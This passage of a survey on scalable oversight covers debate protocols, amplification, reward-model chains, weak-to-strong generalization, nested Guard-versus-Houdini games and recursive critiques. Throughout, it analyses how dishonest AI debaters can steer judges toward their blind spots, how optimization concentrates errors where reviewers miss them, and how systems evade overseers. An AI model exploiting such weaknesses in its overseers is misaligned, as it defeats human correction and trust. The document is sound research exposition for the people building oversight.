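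Checking a single number exposes the false total only because Bob disputed the part that contains the error. If he had disputed the first four numbers by mistake, the judge would have found a correct number and accepted a false total. The method therefore needs an opponent who is able and willing to find the false part, and two debaters who cooperate can make the judge accept any answer.

Claims that need human judgement can be split into parts in a similar way. Whether a long contract does what the client wanted depends on its sections, which depend on their clauses, and the debaters can lead a lawyer to one clause. Since clauses don't add up like numbers, everyone has to agree beforehand on a rule for turning answers about the parts into an answer about the whole, such as "the contract is acceptable if every section is". Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*,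 call this rule an aggregator.

### How large a question a debate can settle

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Polynomial time, the usual meaning of "quickly" in the definitions of P and NP, grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP therefore covers the questions that a single AI system could settle by giving the judge a short written proof. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of P and NP, and most theorists believe that it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

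Many questions about who wins a game belong to PSPACE. Suppose Alice claims that the first player can force a win in a game with 100 moves, each a choice between two options. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply to every move, which can take an enormous amount of text. But Alice can also defend the claim by playing the game against Bob. If she is right and plays perfectly, she wins whatever he does, and a judge who knows the rules has to check only the one game they played out of about $10^{30}$ possible ones. Written as a formula, her claim is

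$$\exists \alpha_1\, \forall \beta_1\, \exists \alpha_2\, \forall \beta_2 \cdots \; V(x, \alpha, \beta) = 1$$

which means that there is a first move $\alpha_1$ for Alice such that, for every reply $\beta_1$ by Bob, there is a second move for Alice, and so on, until the judge's check $V$ on question $x$ comes out in her favour.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. Their result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Nobody knows a fast way to play every such game perfectly, so a real AI system may correctly conclude that a claim is true and still be unable to defend it.

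In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed the problem of computing power with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power. Suppose a judge would trust a count of raters' answers on whether each of 10,000 sources supports a claim. In a debate, Alice predicts all 10,000 answers and announces the count. Bob names one prediction he thinks is wrong, and a rater answers only that question. The debaters must be able to run the whole procedure themselves, so this method covers a narrower class of problems than PSPACE. Alice can write down 10,000 predictions, but not every line of play in a 100-move game.

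### How little the judge has to read

Even if a debate settles a question, the transcript may be too long for anyone to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of it a judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity (DQC) of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript combined, that a judge must read to settle it correctly. The transcript can be any length.

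Their main tool is cross-examination. Think of a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each take two bits and produce one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits for a circuit with $s$ gates, and then three bits of Alice's record, the gate's two inputs and its output. Hence

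$$\text{DQC} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits. If a circuit has many gates but only a few layers, the debaters can reduce this number by tracing a path from the final output back to a single input, with Alice and Bob taking turns to choose the next gate. The judge then reads about one bit per layer.

Cross-examination can also shorten the judge's work. If a debate calls for a judge who reads everything and does a long calculation, Alice can do the calculation instead and write it down for Bob to challenge. This leads to the main theorem, that the problems a judge can settle by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. Here $n$ is the length of the input, and $O(\log n)$ means that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of bits to what the judge reads. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a small string of advice that can depend on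 the length of the input but not on its content.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits one at a time, using each to decide where to look next, has fewer than $2^\ell$ possible places to look. If the answer depends on all $n$ input bits, $2^\ell$ must be at least $n$, so the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge choose at random where to look doesn't help for problems as hard as those in PSPACE.

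The theorem counts bits, though, which is a poor guide to human effort. The debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power, and Alice may have to write an extremely long record. The judge's final step is to compare three bits with a gate's known rule, which leaves no room for interpretation. In the contract dispute, the last step might be deciding whether one clause on page 900 defeats the client's purpose, which could take a lawyer a day and still leave room for disagreement.

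### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All of this depends on Bob knowing which part of a false argument is false. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a way this can fail, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither debater has the computing power to find.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime, meaning it has no factor between 2 and its square root, which has about 300 digits. She splits that range into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But for a well-chosen number, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time, so Bob has to guess which half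 to dispute. Narrowing the range to a single candidate takes about 1,000 rounds, and if the range contains only one factor, he must guess right every time. Alice can produce the whole argument in seconds without knowing where the factor is.

In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test for primes. In a dispute about whether a research project reached the right conclusion, there may be no such test. The judge then has to decide whether to accept long arguments in which Bob can't identify an error. If the judge accepts them, liars win by writing long arguments, but if the judge rejects them, an honest Alice loses whenever her correct argument is long and Bob claims it has an error he can't find. In online comments, Irving said the experiments since 2018 were too weak, in various ways, to detect this problem, so the lack of reports of obfuscated arguments in practice is not very reassuring.

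In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, now the prover, splits her claim as before, but Bob, now the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false part. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

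An example from Li and colleagues shows why this helps. The judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on the subject support it and are correct. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 pass this test, when only 49 do. Bob can tell that about a quarter of the 66 are bad but not which ones, so he gives each a 74% chance of passing. These chances add up to about 49 papers, one short of a majority, so to win, Alice has to find a paper for which 74% is wrong. If she can tell the good papers from the bad ones, a Bob of similar ability can learn to do the same and adjust his estimates. If she can't, she has no way to beat his estimates on average. Bob wins without finding a flaw, using about as much computing power as Alice.

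This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. If Alice had been right that 66 papers pass, Bob's estimates would have to be about 25 points too low on all of them before the majority disappeared. If only 50 passed, being 2 points too low on each would be enough. The claim about the prime number is far less stable. Bob could divide the range into 1,000 parts, give each a 99.9% chance of having no factor and be almost exactly right about all of them, but the claim that no part has a factor depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. The protocol therefore excludes that argument.

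### Making the sensitivity of an argument part of the dispute

Li and colleagues point out that the 2025 guarantee is weaker than the original in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, so a trained Alice could still lie successfully on a few. It also ensures only that, for each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, some reply beats it, and that reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of problems without these weaknesses.

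Alice splits her claim and states which parts are true. Bob then has two options. He can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case she loses at once, or he can pick a part at random, using probabilities that the protocol provides, and continue the debate on it. The measure of sensitivity is a number $\rho$, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. Let $B$ stand for any set of parts that would overturn Alice's conclusion if she were wrong about all of them. Bob gives each part $i$ a weight $w_i$, making the total as small as possible while every such set keeps a weight of at least 1:

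$$\rho = \min_{w \ge 0} \sum_i w_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} w_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } B$$

Bob picks part $i$ with probability $w_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she is wrong about form one of these sets. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a part she is wrong about with probability at least $1/\rho$, even if he doesn't know where her errors are.

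When 66 of 99 papers make up the majority, at least 17 of them have to fail to break it. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or just under 4. The table gives the figures for other claims.

| Alice's claim | Fewest errors that would overturn it | $\rho$ | Bob's chance of picking a false part, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers pass, a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
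| 55 of 99 papers pass, a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 of 99 papers pass, a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 papers pass, and all have to | 1 | 99 | 1% |

In a debate with $d$ rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the judge has to run the debate many times. With five rounds and $\rho = 4$, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,070 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching a lying Alice at least once. By comparison, a person who checked every branch of the same argument, with 99 papers or sub-claims at each step, would face about 9.5 billion final questions.

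Honesty is now a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning that it is the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also proved that no protocol can use substantially fewer steps on the same question if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can only send questions to and get answers from. To do better, theorists would have to make assumptions about how people judge.

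But an honest Alice has to be able to find a stable argument and know the right answers to its parts. A true claim loses if only a sensitive argument supports it. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, since one should distrust any conclusion that could flip on a single piece of evidence when people judge each piece imprecisely. This requirement is a bigger problem in fields where sensitive arguments are normal. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and a program may be unsafe because of one bug, so both belong in the last row of the table.

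The aggregator is another weak point. If 40 of the 66 papers use the same faulty dataset, counting them as independent evidence makes the case look much stronger than it is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that debate and similar methods may not work because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Irving, a proponent of debate, is one of the paper's four authors.

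### When the judge gets the last question wrong

Li and colleagues represent human judgement as a function that returns yes or no to each question, and they build the correct answer to the large question from these smaller answers. Their theorem therefore shows that a debate reaches the conclusion the judge would reach after working through every part of the argument. If the judge is wrong about a part, that conclusion can be false even though the theorem holds.

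Random slips by the judge are manageable, but they are a bigger problem than the proofs suggest. In the five-round debate above, a lying Alice might lose only one run in 1,024. If the judge answers one question in a thousand wrongly, an honest Alice loses about as often, and the judge can hardly tell them apart. The rate of slips has to be well below $\rho^{-d}$, which gets harder to achieve with each round. But if the slips are independent, having three people vote on each final question reduces the error rate to about three in a million.

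Systematic errors are worse because debaters can steer towards them. Suppose Alice honestly defends a true claim, and her argument can end in any of 1,000 final questions. The judge answers 99% of them correctly but would wrongly rule against her on the other 10. Bob chooses the route through the argument, so if he knows where one of those 10 questions is, he can take the debate there and win on this claim every time.

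A dishonest Alice can also steer the debate, because a false claim can usually be split in many ways, each of which puts the false part somewhere else. Suppose there are 200 ways to split it, each leading to a different final question, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of such questions. The chance that at least one of the 200 will fool the judge is 87%. If the judge tends to accept any sentence with a citation, Alice can make the false part a sentence with a citation, and Bob can then lose even if he leads the judge to that sentence.

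The judge's worst error that a debater can reach matters more than the judge's average error. Debaters don't need to understand the judge's psychology to find it, because training will make them steer the debate towards any kind of final question that wins more often than it should, as in other forms of reward hacking. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI systems that do safety research, because optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that an AI system's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so experience with human colleagues may be a poor guide to where to look.

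### Building a protocol around the judge's errors

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people answer at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can choose any set of questions that makes up no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the total and change the judge's answers to them however he likes.

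If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives whichever answers Bob rewrites. Such an argument would also survive the judge's real errors, because Bob can do as much damage as they could. An argument that rests on a single clause of a contract will fail, but one with several separate lines of support may survive. When the debaters have limited computing power, Bob can only rewrite answers to sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and the post gives no proof for that case.

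Bob can't write down every question he wants to reject, because there are far too many. The post suggests freezing a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate starts. For each question the judge answers, someone asks Cliff whether to reject the answer, then resets him so that he can't change his mind as the debate goes on. To check that Cliff doesn't reject too often, one can show him a random sample of questions. But Cliff has to know which answers will matter before Alice has made her argument.

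A deeper difficulty is that "a share of all questions" is ambiguous. It could mean a share of the questions people normally face or of the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, and these may be very different. If debaters learn to end every dispute with an unusual kind of question that makes up less than 1% of ordinary ones, a judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong in every debate. Developers can at least see which questions the debates produce, and they could have a slower, more careful team check a sample of them. The best argument for relying on human judges is that they don't have to be right about everything, and developers can test whether they are right often enough about the questions debaters bring them.

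Two objections from readers of the post are harder to answer. One reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ on questions with no known answers. The reply was that, for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can provide more accurate answers for comparison, as long as the developers know which distribution to sample from. Otherwise, the developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. According to the reply, this second approach "isn't amazing". It bases the safety margin on how much usefulness the developers are willing to give up rather than on how often people are wrong.

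The other objection is that Bob may have too much power. All the questions relevant to a narrow dispute, such as whether phosphorus is the cause of one lake turning green, could make up far less than 1% of all questions. If Bob can choose his set after seeing the topic, he can rewrite every answer that matters, and an honest Alice can't prove anything. The protocol would then be safe, because no false claim gets through, but useless for specific questions. An $\varepsilon$ small enough to let Alice win might be too small to cover the judge's real errors.

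### What juries could add

Another way to deal with systematic errors is to have several judges. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls for solutions to judge hacking, the exploitation of a judge's errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a protocol has to hold up on the worst claims a debater can reach. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

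The arithmetic of majority votes explains why the diversity of a panel of judges matters more than its size. If 15 judges vote independently, the majority is right 95% of the time on a question that each judge has a 70% chance of getting right, but only 5% of the time on a misleading question that each has a 30% chance of getting right. Adding judges improves average accuracy but lowers accuracy on misleading questions, and a debater who can steer the debate will choose those questions.

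A jury helps more when its members have different blind spots. Suppose each of three judges is independently fooled by 1% of questions. A majority is then fooled by only about 0.03%. A liar who can choose among 200 final questions has an 87% chance of finding one that fools a single judge, but only about a 6% chance of finding one that fools a majority. With 10,000 questions, the chance of fooling a majority rises to 95%. A diverse jury makes the liar search longer, but whether this is enough depends on how many arguments the debaters can try, which in training may be a very large number.

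AI jurors may be less diverse than they look, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. People share misconceptions too. If most jurors hold the same mistaken belief, the majority vote will reflect it, however large the jury is.

Carro and colleagues list four questions about juries that Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open: how to use the jurors' confidence, how to make a jury diverse, whether jurors should discuss a case before they vote, and whether to mix people with AI models. Discussion lets a juror who has noticed a flaw point it out to the others, but a juror who sees that most of the others disagree may give up a correct view. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury and got the best results from votes weighted by confidence. However, their debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for claims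 that would fool the jury, so the experiments measured how juries do on average, not how they do against a debater looking for their weakest point.

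## Chains of assessors and how error builds up along them

Some proposals arrange assessors in a chain, where each one helps people train or check the next, rather than asking them all the same question, as a jury does. A rater who can judge only simple work might then supervise difficult work through a series of small steps. But each assessor can pick up the previous one's mistakes, and these may build up along the chain.

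### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a person and an AI system that answers at random. The person can answer easy questions alone. For a harder question, the person thinks of subquestions, gives them to copies of the system and combines the replies. A person with several copies should do at least slightly better than one copy alone, so their joint answers can serve as training data for the system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person H and the system X, and run four processes in parallel:

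1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the software records every subquestion and final answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the questions.

As X improves, so do the answers it learns from. As a practical example, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X could estimate costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve badly, and the person would decide how much each point matters. Such a decision has no outside score, so X has to learn the person's values from how the person combines the answers.

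They tried the method on five artificial tasks. In one, X sees a list of 64 items, each pointing to another, and has to find where following up to 63 pointers from a given start leads. To follow 32 pointers, H asks X to follow 16, then 16 more from there. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples from H per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting and no person took part, so the results don't show whether people can split real questions usefully. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because X gets a long question right only if it gets several shorter ones right.

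### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a chain of agents to improve ratings. The rater starts with a task simple enough to judge and trains an agent on it through a reward model, as in RLHF. That agent then helps the rater judge the outputs of a new agent on a harder task. Once trained, the new agent helps the rater judge the next one, and so on.

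Suppose the final agent has to write a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to score them would take a rater far too long, so helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each helper's job has to be simpler than writing the novel, and the jobs together have to cover everything that matters. If no helper looks at the dialogue, the final agent may write it in any way.

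The rater does a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain grows. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for the whole chain to mathematical induction. If the first agent does what its user wants, and each agent that does so helps to produce another that does, then all of them do. But the argument holds only if the errors at each step stay within bounds, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate or whether developers could design the training to dampen them.

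### How fast a chain could lose accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the chain starts from the correct one. Each assessor passes on the verdict it received, but has a probability $e$ of flipping it, independently of the others. If the verdict is right with probability $p$ before a link, then after the link it is right with probability

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

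So every link multiplies the lead over guessing by $1-2e$. The lead starts at one half, and after $k$ links the accuracy is

$$A_k = \frac{1 + (1-2e)^k}{2}$$

| Flips per link | After 1 link | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 90.9% | 83.4% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 79.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 66.4% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

A 5% error rate would be very good for a single rater, but a chain of ten links with that error rate loses about two thirds of the advantage over random guessing.

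This estimate is still too hopeful in some respects. When there are only two possible answers, a second flip corrects the first, which accounts for 7.6 of the 67.4 points in the ten-link case. If assessors tend to err in one direction, such as accepting bad work, later errors don't correct earlier ones, and the share of bad outputs that the chain still rejects falls to 60% after ten links and 36% after twenty. The rate of flips may also rise along the chain, since the tasks get harder.

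Errors can also build up faster in amplification than in a simple chain, because each answer depends on several others. Suppose X adds a 1% chance of error to each answer, each question splits into two, and one wrong subanswer spoils the result. A question five levels deep then rests on 31 answers and is right only 73% of the time, compared with 95% for a simple chain of five links. In the pointer task, accuracy on the shortest questions quickly reached 100%, so the longer ones could build on correct answers, but few real questions break down into parts that can be answered so reliably.

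The formula also leaves out correlated errors. If every assessor has the same blind spot, covering 5% of items, accuracy can stay at 95% along the whole chain, well above 67.4%. But if reward hacking raises those items to 30% of a system's outputs, accuracy drops to 70% while every assessor still agrees with the one before.

Fresh checks can offset the error that builds up along a chain. Suppose that each link flips 5% of verdicts, and that after every link someone checks the verdicts again, correcting one wrong verdict in five and never spoiling a right one. Accuracy then levels off at about 86% as the chain grows. If the check corrects half of the wrong verdicts, accuracy levels off at about 95%. Even a weak check can therefore stop the decline, provided that it draws on something outside the chain and works as well at the last link as at the first. People would find such checking hardest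 at the far end, where they need the chain because they can't judge the work themselves.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one way to schedule such checks, called "intermittent oversight", in which a person with access to the model examines it whenever it changes. The person brings in outside judgement but gets help from the same model, so they could miss a fault that also distorts that help.

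### Students that do better than their teachers

The formula also assumes that an assessor never improves on what it learned. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models that are now old. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the student closed:

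$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

PGR stands for performance gap recovered. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the larger model could reach 90%, a student that scores 80% has a PGR of 50%.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors gained almost nothing. On the task closest to ordinary rating, predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

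Burns and colleagues also tried a chain. On the chess puzzles, where the large gap between supervisor and student had been the obstacle, they placed two models of intermediate size between them, each learning from the one before. The largest students did much better than when they learned directly from the weak model. The gains were small in early trials on the language benchmarks, and there were none on the preference task.

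The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the labels more closely. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it made small students slightly worse.

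Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the problem may be harder with human supervisors. First, a future system will probably represent human judgment in detail, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's. Second, their models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks, so weak labels could bring out abilities the models already had. A system with abilities beyond any person's may have nothing comparable to draw on.

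Theorists have since worked out when a student corrects its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarizes 2024 work in which the student improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and the gain grows with the mismatch between student and supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier proofs relied on a student with more capacity than its supervisor, a student trained under heavier or different constraints, or training that stopped before the student absorbed the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the supervisor's accuracy and confidence calibration limit the student, and warns against training for too long.

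The result that bears most on chains comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They study students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and in the main case they split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can express and a part that it can't. The student inherits the expressible part in full and filters out the rest. If $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels, then

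$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited part}, \qquad \text{supervisor's error} = \text{inherited part} + \text{filtered part}$$

and the student beats its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than $A$. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The supervisors' accuracy is the same and the outcome is opposite.

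Large language models are not linear in this sense, but the result suggests that random errors tend to disappear, because they follow no pattern that a student could easily represent. A simple false rule, such as trusting any sentence with a citation, is likely to persist. Students would then correct the independent errors that the chain formula includes but pass on the shared errors that it leaves out.

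No amount of unlabelled data can show a developer whether learning from a particular supervisor will help or harm the student. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical unlabelled data, one where it helps and one where it harms. Without correct labels, any method of telling the cases apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A few correct labels can be enough, and the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student. This is another reason to have some trusted human labels at every link, and they matter most when the work changes along the chain. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the student is given different kinds of examples from those it trained on.

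### Nested oversight as a series of games

In nested oversight, people use a trusted system to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger system passes, they trust it to check the next, until they reach the system they care about. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify this by treating each check as a game between an overseer (Guard) and a system trying to get past it (Houdini).

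They rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess. If Guard has rating $E_G$ and Houdini has $E_H$, then Guard's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Guard's expected chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when Guard is 400 points behind. Each model received one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to the model's general capability, measured by its Chatbot Arena score. They assumed a line with up to three pieces. The rating is flat while the model is too weak to play the game, rises in a straight line with capability, and goes flat again once more capability no longer helps. The slopes for Guard and Houdini show whether progress in AI favours the overseer or the system it oversees.

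Fourteen models played four games. In the party game Mafia, five players try to find the one among them who is secretly working against the group. In the debate game, a judge without access to the source text decides between two debaters. In the coding game, one model tries to find a flaw that another has hidden in a program. In the role-playing game, one model tries to escape another's control, while a third decides what happens.

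Stronger models were better judges in the debate game but not better debaters, which favours the overseer. In Mafia, they were better at both deception and detection, but detection improved faster. In the coding game, the rating of Houdini, who hides flaws in code, rose faster than that of Guard, who looks for them. But stronger models won more often as Houdini only because more of their hidden flaws worked. A working flaw was no harder to detect when a stronger model had written it.

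To go from single games to a chain, Engels and colleagues divide the total capability gap into $n$ equal steps, multiply Guard's chances of winning at each step, and look for the $n$ that gives the best odds. One lost game makes the whole chain fail, so two errors cannot cancel out.

Adding steps to a chain doesn't always help. Suppose that ability in the game rises point for point with general capability, and that the target system is 400 points above the first overseer. If an overseer and a system of equal capability are evenly matched, a single check succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two checks of 200 points raises the success rate of each to 24%, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points at equal capability, one check across the whole gap succeeds 50% of the time, two checks both succeed 58% of the time, and four all succeed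 52% of the time. A chain helps only if the game favours the overseer, and even then each extra link adds another chance to fail.

For a gap of 400 points in general capability, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

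The debate figure looks best mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. A 1.7-point advantage over random choice is weak evidence that oversight works.

Engels and colleagues measured only the single games. The 14 models spanned 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 is wider than the whole range. The nested rates come from extending the fitted lines, assuming that they continue straight and that each step is independent. No model checked another and then took over as the next overseer. The Houdinis were also playing a part set by a prompt, and a system that was really trying to escape might behave differently. Engels and colleagues say that errors in real oversight could compound or weaken from one step to the next.

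The ranking of games by slope is more reliable than the percentages because it comes from games the models played. But winning these games is far from enough to show that a model can be trusted as an overseer, as nested oversight requires. For example, a model that fails to get past Guard in Mafia may still be dishonest when it plays Guard.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than the work it criticizes, a critique of that critique might be easier still. People could then supervise work far beyond their own ability by judging only the last critique in the chain. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, with people judging people, people judging AI, and AI judging AI.

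In one procedure, two participants each answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A third person reads both answers and writes a critique that includes a verdict on the question. Another person reads two of these critiques, along with the original answers, and gives a new verdict. The process can continue with further levels of critique.

For the human-human arm, Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them 64 questions on each of five tasks. They compared every stage with a majority vote that used the same amount of labour. One critique of critiques requires two answers, two critiques and the final judgement, so they compared it with a vote of five answers, or with two answers and a vote of three critiques.

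| Task | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

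Accuracy rose at every stage, and people became more confident without taking much longer. On Chinese reading, they took about 18 minutes for an answer and about 10 for a critique of critiques. Wen and colleagues took two tasks one level further, where accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics. A vote of three judgements from the level below reached 63.0% and 91.2%.

The table gives stronger evidence that critiques help than that critiques of critiques add anything further. A vote of three critiques beat a vote of five answers on four of the five tasks. The critique of critiques scored 0 to 4 points higher than the vote of three critiques, with an average gain of 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. Sampling error on 64 questions is about 4 to 6 points.

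It is also hard to tell whether judging a critique is easier. Someone judging two critiques sees the question, both answers and both critiques, and can work out the answer themselves. A good score may therefore come from the extra material rather than from critiques being easier to judge. The study has no group that sees two extra answers in place of the critiques, which would be a cleaner test. The participants could also answer most of the questions, while the idea is meant for work that nobody could assess directly.

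In the human-AI arm, the same people judged answers and critiques written by Qwen2.5, an open model. The mathematics and English questions were harder, and Qwen2.5 answered them better than the people did.

| Questions and model size | People alone | Model alone | People judging its answers | People judging its critiques | People judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
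| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People working alone did worse than the model, but when they judged its answers they did better than the model alone in all four settings, by 1.6 to 7 points, which is encouraging. Moving up to judging the model's critiques helped in three settings and hurt in one, but moving up another level hurt in three and helped in one. This suggests that judging does not get steadily easier with each level. Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the results don't cover the questions it reliably gets wrong, where people most need oversight to work.

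The AI-AI arm used five benchmarks and averaged ten runs. In most cases, critiques and critiques of critiques did little or no better than the model's original answers. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that two models often got wrong. On the mathematics questions in this group, Qwen2.5 14B improved from 31.7% to 34.6%, then to 35.2% and 35.9%. Some of this gain may come from the selection, because questions chosen for low scores tend to score higher on the next attempt.

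Qwen's critiques reached the right verdict 98.4% of the time when it saw two right answers, 55.5% when it saw one right and one wrong, and 1.1% when it saw two wrong. Google's Gemma 2 9B recovered from two wrong answers in 13.6% of cases, from two wrong critiques in 4.8%, and one level higher in 2.7%.

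## Experiments in which people rate with help from a stronger AI

In Wen and colleagues' study, people who judged a model's answers were right slightly more often than the model itself. This is a high standard because raters who get help from a stronger AI have to catch some of its mistakes to outperform it, whereas they can outperform unaided raters just by copying it. In experiments since 2022, aided raters have often outperformed unaided raters but have much less often outperformed the AI.

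### The first experiments

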